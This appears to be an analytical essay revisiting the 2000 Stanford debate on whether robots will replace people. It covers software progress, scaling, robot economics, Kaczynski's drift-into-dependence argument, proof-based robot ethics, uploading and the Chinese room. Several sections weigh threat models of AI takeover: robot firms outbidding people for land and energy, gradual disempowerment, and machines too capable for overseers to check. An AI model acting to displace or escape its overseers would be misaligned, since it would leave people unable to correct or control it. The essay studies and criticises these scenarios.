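Koza got the most impressive results in this field on problems with a clear score. By 1999 he and his colleagues had used genetic programming to re-create ten patented inventions. One was a transistor circuit that Sidney Darlington had patented at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1953. The researchers specified the electrical behaviour they wanted, and a simulator calculated what each candidate circuit would do. The score measured how far the two differed, so nobody had to understand why a circuit was good.

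At Stanford, Koza accepted that machines could match people on such tasks, but said that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computation. He measured computation in "brain-seconds" of 10¹⁵ operations each, assuming that the brain has 10¹² connections that can each act about a thousand times a second. (Kurzweil counted a hundred times as many connections.) According to Kaplan's notes, Koza's experiments began to give results comparable to human work at one to three brain-seconds. A personal computer in 2000 needed about twelve days to perform one brain-second of computation.

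Evolving a mind would take vastly more computation. Suppose each candidate needed a year of experience before it could be scored, and the search used 1,000 candidates for 1,000 generations. The search would have to simulate a million years of brain activity, or about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, which would have taken a personal computer of 2000 about a trillion years. These assumptions are only illustrative, but under almost any reasonable choice the search would have been impractical on the hardware of the time.

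Linksvayer doubted that this mattered much, because a program that has evolved once can be copied without limit. Kurzweil made the same point about his speech-recognition software. Copying does reduce the cost of using a mind, but somebody still has to pay to develop the first one.

Koza's later record suggests that hardware did help. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence*, a 2003 summary, describes steadily more substantial results over five successive increases in computer time, each about tenfold. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) reports at least 76 results that matched human work, and Koza again found that they broadly followed the growth in available computing power. So software in genetic programming did improve with Moore's law, though each step required a large increase in computing power, and a count of circuits and similar designs is weak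 evidence about minds.

### Lanier and the reverse Moore's law

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, had little hope for evolved software. He wrote that more than a decade of work had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. The essay appeared on the website Edge, and *Wired* carried a version in December 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*. Lanier also attacked beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information. He asked readers to judge his argument about software separately from his views on consciousness.

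He proposed a reverse Moore's law, under which programs grow slower and more bloated as processors get faster. His example was an indexing program that let him search the files on his laptop. It had taken about an hour to run ten years earlier, but now had to run overnight on a far more powerful laptop.

Part of the explanation is that, for many algorithms, doubling the size of the problem more than doubles the work. If speed and storage both double every 18 months, each grows about a hundredfold in ten years. If the work rises as the 1.5th power of the amount of data, a hundred times the data takes a thousand times the work. A machine a hundred times as fast would then need ten hours to process the larger data set, while the old machine needed one hour for the smaller one. Lanier also blamed uneven progress among components, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which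 computers could read disks.

Lanier also blamed what he called brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote. A small mismatch between two pieces of code can stop both, and as a system grows it fills up with old code that programmers are afraid to remove. Deadlines make this worse, since each programmer saves time now by leaving problems for the next. Lanier concluded that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks" where nearly everybody maintained computers.

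Lanier also argued against waiting for part of a system to improve itself. Computers and living things are both built in layers, with quickly changing parts on top of slowly changing ones. Germs can quickly become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change much. He therefore saw no reason to expect a neural network running on Linux to grow large enough to rewrite the operating system.

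In a separate essay, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier questioned the exponential curves themselves. He wrote that somebody could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the recent failures on Mars and conclude that space exploration was inevitably winding down. This is a fair warning about choosing points to fit a curve, but a weak reply to the hardware data, which cover dozens of machines. Lanier's distinction between quantity and quality was a stronger argument. Computers had certainly become bigger and faster, but it did not follow that computer science was improving at the same rate.

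Some of the replies were scornful. *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, another mailing-list post (Du Pasquier, 2002), quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism". The roboticist Rodney Brooks called him "a closet Searlean", meaning that Lanier shared Searle's belief that computers could not be conscious. Brooks's label may describe Lanier's view of consciousness, but it does not address his argument about software.

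### Kurzweil's answers

Kurzweil had claimed at Stanford that something like Moore's law applied to software as well. Linksvayer was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. He gave a fuller answer the following year in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), where he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said that three or four of his employees could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or longer to do 25 years earlier.

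This estimate largely supports Holland's objection. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, it would grow nearly 30-fold between 2001 and 2030, while hardware that doubled in power every year, as Kurzweil expected, would become about 500 million times as powerful.

His example of speech recognition looks more dramatic. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words and required a pause between them. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech. The number of words per dollar had risen ten-thousandfold. But prices also fall when a product sells to a mass market, and cheap, fast processors made the larger vocabularies possible, so the figure does not measure progress in software alone.

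Kurzweil had better replies to some of Lanier's complaints. He wrote that programs felt slow because users kept asking for more features, and that anyone who doubted the progress should try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He also argued that complicated software didn't have to be fragile, since automatic landing systems and critical care monitors very rarely failed. He expected that self-organising programs, such as neural networks, could become more complex without the brittleness of handwritten rules.

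His main answer was that researchers would copy the brain. They would scan it, work out what each region did, and write programs that did the same. He agreed that nobody would program intelligence link by link, and that a large genetic algorithm would not produce it unaided. He expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and the software for human-level intelligence by around 2030. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and his software helped a speech recogniser pick out one voice against background sounds.

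Kurzweil supported this with a calculation about the human genome. It contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he thought that only 23 million bytes of useful information remained, less than in Microsoft Word. Describing the connections of an adult brain would take about a million times as much information, so he inferred that the genome specifies fairly simple processes, and that randomness and experience supply the rest. The inference makes it plausible that a short program could learn to be intelligent, but it doesn't show how to find that program. The genome also works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

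Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of seeing only the difficulties in one's current work. His example was the biochemists who, in 1985, had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. If the pace doubles every year, the whole job takes about fourteen. The example works because everybody knew what a finished genome would look like and how to add the next piece. Kurzweil needed brain scanning to make creating intelligence a similar task, but even with a complete map of the brain's connections, people would still have to work out what those connections compute.

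### How Go fell

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined search with learning. DeepMind trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict strong players' moves, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. It trained a second network on self-play games to estimate who was winning. During a game, the program searched mainly among the moves the first network rated highly and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions.

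AlphaGo's neural networks scored board positions, which nobody had been able to write a program to do by hand. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. A successor that learned only from the rules and self-play surpassed AlphaGo the following year.

Holland was right that faster exhaustive search would never master Go, and his larger boards would still put perfect play out of reach. But the engineers did not need a theory of Go to succeed, only learning methods, a great deal of hardware, and a game with a clear winner. Adding a row to the board makes perfect play vastly harder, but it does not make a person much harder to beat, because the person cannot search the extra positions either.

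### Scale without a theory

Large language models are a more serious challenge to Holland's view. Each is a neural network, made of simple units whose connection strengths change during training. The training program feeds it a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and measures the error. The program then calculates how a small change in each connection would alter that error, and adjusts all the connections together. A genetic algorithm tries mutations without calculating which will help, so this method takes far less computation to improve a system with billions of adjustable parts.

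In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased the size of the network, the text it trained on and the computing power. With the other two increased in proportion, ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11 percent. Companies could therefore predict a larger model's error before training it. Like Moore's law, this is an observed trend, and it does not explain why lower error should bring the ability to translate, answer questions or write programs. Developers obtained those abilities without the settled theory of intelligence that Holland had thought they would need.

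His warning about prediction fared better. None of the forecasts from 2000 anticipated machines of this kind. He was also right that the difficulty lay in the fitness measure and the training environment. Next-word prediction gave developers a score that a computer could calculate billions of times without human help, and existing human writing served as the environment. The score was imperfect, since predicting text is different from being useful or truthful, so companies added training in which people rated the answers.

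Koza was right about the amount of computation. By 2025, outside estimates put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ operations. By his measure, that is more than 10¹¹ brain-seconds, or over 3,000 years of brain activity, although an arithmetic operation is not really equivalent to a signal between neurons.

Software for learning also improved faster than anyone on either side had claimed. Epoch AI and its collaborators estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is faster than Moore's law and much faster than the six-year doubling time Kurzweil gave for programmers' productivity. However, the estimate covers only one task, which has an exact score, and developers needed powerful computers to test the improvements.

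Kurzweil was right that self-organising methods would succeed where handwritten rules had failed, but brain scanning did not provide the design. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and completed that of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. Between those two maps, the number of neurons doubled about every four years. At that pace, a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would be ready early in the twenty-second century. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support Kurzweil's forecast of thirty years.

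The part of Lanier's essay that has dated most is his claim that people had shown no sign of being able to write software that could itself write software. By 2026 language models were writing much of the code at AI companies. People still set the goals, however, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its quality. Lanier's complaint in 2000 was partly that there was too much code. He was also right that old layers of software last. The models generally run on Linux, a descendant of Unix, the 1970s design he had hated as a student.

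Evolutionary methods have returned, now combined with language models. The website A History of AI describes AlphaEvolve, a system DeepMind released in May 2025 in which a language model proposes the mutations. Because the model can change a program without breaking it, fewer attempts are wasted. In its first year the system found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, and beat a record in matrix algebra that had stood for over half a century. In both cases a computer could check whether a new program was better than the last, but housework has no such automatic test.

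## How people would be replaced, and by what kind of successor

The people who expected replacement also had to explain how capable machines would bring it about. Moravec expected robots to outcompete people for resources. Kaczynski described people growing so dependent on machines that they lost control of their own affairs, and Kurzweil thought people would turn into machines by degrees. (Joy feared all of these, and also engineered diseases and gray goo, in which self-copying assemblers consume the living world.)

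### Marsupials in a free market

In a passage of *Robot* that Joy reprinted, Moravec argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would do to people what placental mammals had done to the marsupials of South America. The continent was once an island, he wrote, full of marsupials, mammals that carry their young in pouches, including counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years, although their metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems were only slightly better.

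In this scenario, robot firms would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, bidding up the prices of all three until people could no longer afford to live. This could happen even if the robots did not dislike people or even notice them.

The natural history is less certain than Moravec made it sound. Palaeontologists now think that South America's large pouched predators had died out before the northern cats and dogs arrived. The continent's deer-like animals were placental mammals that had evolved there, and a few kinds survived until the end of the last ice age, more than two million years after the land bridge formed. About a hundred species of opossum still live there, and one has spread as far north as Canada. So animals with a slight advantage did not reliably wipe out their competitors. Moravec had a better precedent, which he mentioned only in brackets. People have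 displaced countless species, and their advantage in intelligence was large.

Moravec did not expect robots to squeeze humans out at once, because governments interfere with markets, above all by collecting taxes. Taxes on robot labour could keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. People's main job in the 21st century would be to keep the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be nice. In *Hello, HAL*, a New York Times review of the new books, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) described the arrangement as robot-run industries "that we tax to siphon off their wealth". Joy called it a textbook dystopia. He noted that Moravec still expected the robots to succeed us eventually, so the taxes would only delay that outcome.

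A picture caption in Casti's review for *Nature* describes a gentler succession, in which super-intelligent robots will be heirs "sharing our goals and values". The marsupial story gives no reason to expect that, because the northern mammals took over the continent but inherited nothing from the animals they replaced. Robots will share human values only if somebody builds those values into them.

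### When trade protects the weaker party

Economists' standard reply to fears of this kind is the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, provided each specialises in what it gives up least to produce.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can make 100 circuit boards or ten shirts, while a person can make one of either. The robot's owner gives up ten boards for every shirt the robot sews, while the person gives up only one. If she spends the hour sewing and trades her shirt to the owner for five boards, she ends up with five boards instead of the one she could have made, and the owner gets a shirt for five boards instead of ten.

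Her protection depends on robot time being scarce. An owner who can order another robot no longer has to choose between boards and shirts, and the most he will pay for a shirt is the cost of running a robot for six minutes. If an hour of robot time costs a dollar, counting electricity, materials and floor space, a shirt costs ten cents, so she can earn at most ten cents an hour sewing. She would earn one cent an hour making boards. Ricardo's rule still holds and she still has a job, but ten cents an hour may not buy enough food.

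Whether it does depends on the price of food and shelter. Robots would make many things cheaper, and her ten cents would buy ten circuit boards, twice as many as before. But food takes land and energy. If a robot firm can earn more from a field by covering it with solar panels than a farmer can by growing wheat, the price of wheat must rise until farming pays as much. So Moravec was right to put matter, energy and space at the centre of his argument. His conclusion follows when robots are cheap to copy and the things people need to live on stay scarce. If robots are in short supply, or land and energy are plentiful, workers can do well even if robots are better at every job.

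The economist Robin Hanson had modelled the effect of machines on wages by the time of the Stanford meeting. In his model, machines at first raise wages, because they take over some jobs and make people in the remaining jobs more productive. Once machines can do nearly every job, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

Something similar happened to working horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could pull as much as ever, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and owners stopped breeding replacements.

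Unlike horses, people own the land, mines and power stations that robot firms would need, and landowners get richer when land prices rise. Competition from robots would therefore first hurt people who live on their wages. It would hurt everybody only if the owners sold their property or lost control of it to firms that no longer answered to human shareholders. Taxes could easily support the wage earners, since robots would have multiplied the output available to tax. Moravec's tax remedy is weakest politically, because it needs a government that stays stronger than the firms it taxes and continues to care about citizens whose labour it no longer needs.

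### Dependence and the elite

In the passage Kurzweil quoted, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so no human work is necessary. He argues that either the machines would then make their own decisions without oversight, or people would keep control of them.

If the machines decide for themselves, he says, nobody can guess how they will behave, and the human race is at their mercy. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. People would drift:

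1. Society and its problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of the decisions, because the results are better.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make at all.
4. By then, turning the machines off would amount to suicide, so the machines are in effective control.

One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the killings criminally insane but still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He compared the passage's scenario with other unintended consequences, such as the resistant bacteria bred by overuse of antibiotics and the DDT-resistant mosquitoes bred by the campaign against malaria. In both cases people misjudged a complex system, but they noticed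 the resistance and could cut back, which Kaczynski's last step rules out.

That step confuses dependence on a system with obedience to it. A modern city cannot switch off its electricity supply without many deaths, but the supply does not govern the city. People can replace parts of it, dismiss its managers, and complain about outages. They lose control only if they can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones, or have no other system to turn to. Judging a decision is often easier than making it; a patient who could never perform an operation can usually tell whether it worked. The argument is stronger for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, such as how to run an economy, because by the time anyone can judge them, there may be nobody left who knows how to do the job differently. Researchers returned to this argument in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment".

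In the other half of the passage, Kaczynski supposed that people keep control of the machines. An ordinary person might control his own car or computer, he wrote, but a tiny elite would control the large systems, and the rest of humanity would be a useless burden to it. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would meet everyone's physical needs, see that each person had a wholesome hobby, and treat the dissatisfied as patients. People would have nothing to strive for, so the elite would have to engineer away their need for the "power process," Kaczynski's term for, roughly, pursuing goals that take real effort. He thought people altered in this way might be happy but would live as domestic animals.

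Kaczynski takes for granted that control of the machines will be concentrated, and says it already is. He does not consider a large electorate that owns the machines in common, or at least taxes them. Leaving this case out is fair only if political rights depend on economic usefulness. Rulers have often conceded rights to people whose taxes and military service they needed, and a ruler with robots would need neither. But many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, and nobody regards them as domestic animals. Both halves of Kaczynski's argument depend on whether people can keep the institutions they built once they are no longer needed.

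### Proving that a robot will behave

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, rejected the claim that nobody can know in advance what an intelligent machine will do. In his slides for a 2006 talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, he asks how people can ensure that powerful robots always behave ethically, and how they can know this beforehand, and he sums up Joy's answer as "We can't."

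Bringsjord's own answer is to let a robot perform an action only after it has proved that its ethical code permits it. Human overseers choose the code and translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Programmers then implement the logic in software. The proof must also be expressible in plain English. His example is an intensive care ward in 2020, where one robot looks after a patient on life support and another looks after a stable patient who badly needs an expensive pain medicine. The doubtful actions are ending the life support and delaying the medicine. Bringsjord wrote several rival codes as formulas, so that a proof could establish what each would lead to before any robot acted.

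If this worked, it would remove the assumption that people cannot constrain robots. Joy's pessimism needs that assumption because the machines' power alone does not imply a dark future.

A robot that must prove an action is permissible before taking it might wait for ever. In a sufficiently expressive logic, a program can find any proof that exists, but no program can always establish that there isn't one. Bringsjord's solution was to have people help with the proofs, because machines are "such dim reasoners". That is a reasonable plan for hospital robots, but it doesn't address the case that worried Kaczynski and Joy, in which the machines reason better than their overseers. The proofs also depend on an accurate description of the world. If the formulas omit a drug's side effect, the robot could prove that giving the drug is permissible even though it would kill the patient.

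AI companies mostly train large neural networks instead and test samples of their behaviour. In Bringsjord's terms this is enumerative induction, inferring future cases from observed ones, and he warned that it "will get us killed".

Proving that robots will follow an ethical code does little to stop people from gradually handing decisions over to them. In Kaczynski's scenario, people do this because the machines behave well, so better-behaved machines might speed it up. And if an elite chooses the code, that is the code the robots will follow. Bringsjord more or less accepted this, since he thought people should fear what some humans might do with robots more than the robots themselves.

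He also doubted that human-level machines would come at all. If the mind were a computation, he argued, half a century of concerted work should have produced a mind in a machine, yet no machine could converse like a bright toddler. Machines later learned to converse before they could tidy a room, but he had said that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

### Merging with the machines

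Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines in small steps, some of them already taken. In a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that devices already replaced some brain functions in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease. He expected more implants to follow, and brains to be directly connected to computers by 2029. By the end of the century, he predicted, most people would give up their bodies. The technology critic Stephen Talbott (1999), in *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, quoted Kurzweil's forecast that these people would live as software and take physical form in "instantly reconfigurable nanobot swarms". They would survive accidents by keeping backup copies of themselves.

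Moravec had imagined uploading as surgery, in a passage that a horrified reviewer quoted in The New York Review of Books. A robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of the patient's brain and lets the simulation take over that layer's output. The living tissue still receives signals but no longer affects anything, so the surgeon removes it and goes on to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws its hand and the body dies. The patient has stayed awake throughout without losing his train of thought. He finds himself in a new body of whatever style and colour he likes.

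If a brain is copied all at once and the original is still alive when the copy wakes up, they are two people, and the original has gained nothing. The gradual procedure is meant to avoid this problem. Searle, in The New York Review of Books, credited Kurzweil with recognising this puzzle but thought he had missed a worse one. He asked which of a thousand copies would vote, own the house or be married to the spouse. The gradual procedure also faces this problem, because the patient ends up as a program that a second machine could run too. Two separate people can't both be identical to the original patient, so either uploading does not preserve the person or, as the philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, survival doesn't require identity. Bringsjord complained that Joy, Moravec and Hillis all simply assumed that a person is software which can run in one body or another.

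Hillis was referring to humans merging with robots when he told Joy that the changes would be gradual and that people would get used to them. Joy was not entirely surprised, because Kurzweil's book had already quoted Hillis as saying, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it."

This prediction is plausible, since people have got used to pacemakers and artificial hips, but it leaves open whether the result would be good. Many small changes can add up to a very large one, and the people who approve of the last step will have been altered by the earlier ones. Their approval, like the contentment of Kaczynski's engineered hobbyists, would not show that the result was good. Talbott similarly worried that people who spent their lives with computers might narrow their own thinking until it resembled computation, and by the middle of the century would find it only reasonable to say that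 Kurzweil had been right.

Joy answered that a robotic existence would probably not be like a human one "in any sense that we understand". He thought the robots would in no sense be our children, and that our humanity might well be lost. He gave little argument for this. A person with a cochlear implant is plainly human, and Joy did not say at what point a person with more implants would stop being human.

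Kurzweil's own figures support Joy's argument. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand human brains in 2029. If that amount doubled every year, $1,000 would buy the power of about a billion brains by 2049. Someone who had merged with such a machine would do only about a billionth of his thinking with his biological brain, whether or not he was still the same person.

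Merger might not be a free choice either. Kurzweil predicted that people who did not use implants would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues with those who do." Anyone who declined would face the competition Moravec described, except that the superior competitors would be former humans. According to Joy, Moravec wrote about how dangerous a human could become "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot."

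### The Chinese room

Much of the appeal of merger, and of having machines as descendants, depends on whether the machines would be conscious. Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program could never be enough to make a machine conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment, in which a man who speaks English but knows no Chinese is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching symbols with other symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of it. The rule book corresponds to a program and the man to the computer running it. Searle concluded that if following the program does not make the man understand Chinese, it does not make a computer understand it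 either.

The story illustrates a short argument. A program consists of syntax, which is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape. Thoughts are about something, so they have meaning, or semantics. Syntax alone isn't enough for semantics, so running a program isn't enough for thought.

Kurzweil replied that the man in Searle's Chinese Room is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system. He argued that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also accused Searle of circular reasoning and of describing something impossible, since a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that did not understand language.

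Searle rightly rejected the charge of circularity in the same issue. Anyone who imagines being in the room can see that they would not understand, and Searle relied on this rather than assuming that the man fails to understand because he is a computer. On the larger point, Searle replied that if the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, neither does the whole system. That reply is not enough, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, and Searle himself would have to accept Kurzweil's example of neurons. But Kurzweil showed only that the system might understand, and did not explain how shuffling notes would produce meaning.

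Searle and Kurzweil also argued about whether copying what the brain does would copy the mind. Searle had written that a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. Kurzweil replied that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest it, and that he had in mind "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, which would share its causal powers. Searle thought the phrase hid the problem, because a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in producing the right answer but doesn't have the conscious thoughts that a person has while doing the sum.

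Searle saw no objection in principle to a conscious artificial brain made of something other than living tissue, provided it had whatever power lets neurons cause consciousness. A conscious successor is therefore possible in his view, but its builders would have to know which features of the brain produce consciousness, and they could not learn this from how well a machine converses.

That last point has held up well. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 computers would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them. Language models can already make such claims, but the claims are poor evidence because the models learned from a great deal of text in which people describe their feelings. The performance of these models also counts against Kurzweil's confidence that a machine without understanding would quickly be unmasked. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges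 in five-minute text conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was playing a persona. Either the model understood what it was saying, or a machine without understanding can pass as human for at least five minutes. People who know exactly how such models work still disagree about which is true.

### Moravec's theory of minds as interpretations

Moravec had already written to the New York Times about McGinn's review. In that letter (Moravec 1999, *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*), he said McGinn had called the Chinese room a "devastating" argument against machine understanding. Tech Monitor reported that McGinn also objected that the authors relied too much on the Turing test, which he regarded as mere behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind is only a matter of behaving in certain ways. He added that nobody knows how brains produce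 consciousness. This is a reason to be agnostic, because without that knowledge nobody is in a good position to promise conscious machines or to rule them out.

Searle's review appeared that spring and drew a longer reply from Moravec (1999), *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. Moravec estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. (By Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ instructions a second, a man carrying out one instruction a second would need about three million years.) Moravec argued that at that scale the man is a cog in a vast paper machine, and that it is silly to look for the understanding in his head, since it would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper.

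Moravec went further than Kurzweil and explained what he thought a mind was. He argued that the same pattern in a computer's memory can stand for a number, a piece of text or a sound, depending on how somebody reads it, and that in a robot it can stand for a belief or a feeling. An observer who finds it useful to treat a robot as having feelings attributes them to it. Searle would call such feelings "extrinsic", meaning that they exist only in the observer's interpretation. Moravec answered that one thing we attribute to people is the ability to make attributions. An entity with that ability can attribute beliefs and consciousness to itself, regardless of what outside observers think, and in his view this gives it an inner life.

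But attributing a belief to oneself already looks like a mental act. If printing "I am in pain" counts as self-attribution, a program can do it easily, and doing it proves very little. If the program must also mean what it prints, that still leaves open what it takes for a program to mean something.

Moravec also responded to an objection that the philosopher Hilary Putnam and Searle had each raised. If a mind exists wherever something can be interpreted as having one, then even a rock contains a mind, because its moving particles can be interpreted that way. Moravec accepted this and saw no contradiction in it. He said the interpretations needed would be too complicated for people to work out, so the minds in rocks could never affect us. McGinn thought this part of *Robot* confused and incomprehensible. The position is at least coherent, but it undercuts Moravec's own hopes. If rocks already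 contain minds, a future full of conscious robots differs from a future full of rocks only in that we could have recognised the robots' minds, and it is hard to see why anyone should take comfort in having robots as successors.

Another philosopher, Diane Proudfoot, reviewed Kurzweil's book for *Science* in April 1999. According to Talbott, she found that he was not much of a historian or philosopher, and that his blunders in those fields inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". Her criticism is a fair warning about his claims on consciousness, which are philosophical, but it matters less for his hardware forecasts, where his record can be checked directly.

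### Successors that feel nothing

Hofstadter left Searle's position, that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind, off the Stanford panel. Its absence matters little to the arguments about competition and dependence. A robot firm can outbid people for land whether or not its robots feel anything, and the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described requires only that machines make better decisions than people do.

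If Searle is right that running a program isn't enough to produce consciousness, uploading kills the person being uploaded, and nobody else would be able to tell. In remarks printed in Partisan Review, Kurzweil imagined his own copy waking up in a machine, remembering his childhood in Queens and visits to his Aunt Edith's house, and announcing that the technology really worked. An unconscious copy would say the same thing, because it would have the same memories and habits of speech. Friends would be reassured, and some would choose to be uploaded too, so the mistake about consciousness could spread through a whole population without anyone noticing.

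Moravec's comparison with parents also depends on the successors being conscious. Parents accept that their children will outlive them partly because the children will have lives of their own to enjoy. If the mind children have no experiences, they cannot enjoy their lives, however much they build or discover. Even if they are conscious, replacement might still be a disaster, because conscious beings can suffer and because the people they displaced would have lost their own futures.

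### Kelly's answer, word by word

Kelly measured the time to 2100, the year in the symposium's title, in human generations of 25 years. Civilisation was about 10,000 years old, or 400 generations, and 2100 was four generations away. If people turned into robots by then, he said, civilised humans would have had the shortest lifespan of any species in the history of life. The comparison is unfair, because civilised humans are not a species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations.

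He predicted a hundred-year identity crisis over the meaning of "humanity". People would keep asking what humans are and what they are good for, and by 2100 they would be amazed that anyone in 2000 had thought they knew the answers.

Kelly's discussion of the word "replace" was the most direct answer anybody gave to the marsupial example. He argued that replacement is rare in nature. There are some two million species because most new ones find a new niche, or fit in between existing ones, without pushing any out. Casti had opened his review with the estimate that about 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, but Kelly held that most extinctions have other causes, such as a change in climate or a comet impact. Palaeontologists have since found evidence in South America that agrees with him. His argument is weaker for robots, because companies build them to do human jobs, whereas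 new species do not arise in order to do what an old one does. Kelly concluded that people were far more likely to redefine themselves than to disappear, though Joy would have counted some of those redefinitions as disappearance.

Kelly liked Moravec's idea that robots are our children. He argued that parents train children for the day they let them go, and would be disappointed by a child who never left their control. He concluded that people should instil values in robots so that they make responsible decisions on their own. He thought some worry was healthy, as it is for the parents of a teenager.

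Discussing the word "spiritual", he compared building an artificial mind to meeting an extraterrestrial. He said a pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic, but nobody feels threatened because its intelligence is so unlike ours. He expected most artificial minds to be just as alien, and saw no reason to manufacture human ones when people can so easily have children. But minds unlike ours can still compete with us for electricity, and a calculator feels harmless mainly because it does only arithmetic.

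Kelly took the word "will" as a question about what technology wants, meaning the direction in which it tends to develop. Technology gets smaller and faster, and he guessed that it also tends towards doing whatever humans do. He nevertheless thought that robots would mostly do the work people did not want, leaving people free to do anything they liked. Comparative advantage gives that hope some support while robots are scarce, but very little once they are cheap. Kelly ultimately relied on the robots' goodwill, saying that humans find great value in other creatures and that he saw no reason why robots would not find humans just as valuable. But humans have driven many species to extinction despite valuing other creatures, usually because they wanted the land.

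## Joy's argument from self-replication

Competition from machines and dependence on them become dangerous only if machines are about as capable as people. Joy also had an argument about much simpler things, provided they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but one robot can become many and quickly get out of control. He never set the argument out formally, but it has five steps:

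1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can all produce things that copy themselves.
2. Using them to do harm takes knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, outside the government laboratories that produced earlier weapons, so the knowledge will spread.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do damage that once took a state, and ordinary laboratories will be able to do it by accident.
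5. Once the copying is under way, the damage grows by itself, and people may be unable to stop or reverse it.

Joy argued that one crime or mistake could end the human species, a danger he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction. The worry about runaway copying was older than his argument, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces it to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Joy was more concerned with how many people would soon have the means to cause such a disaster.

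The danger grows with the number of people who hold such a weapon. If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that somebody uses it that year is one in 100,000 with ten holders and about 63 percent with a million. Joy's example came from *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a contagious disease in revenge. Joy wrote that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

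### The contrast with older weapons

Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required practically unobtainable materials and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical weapons usually took large programmes. Most of this work was military, but GNR had obvious commercial uses, and Joy believed that companies were doing almost all of the development, under competitive pressure and with nothing to gain from publicising the dangers. He also expected less warning, because the last step in building the atomic bomb was large and hard, while a breakthrough in self-replication might come as suddenly as the first cloned mammal.

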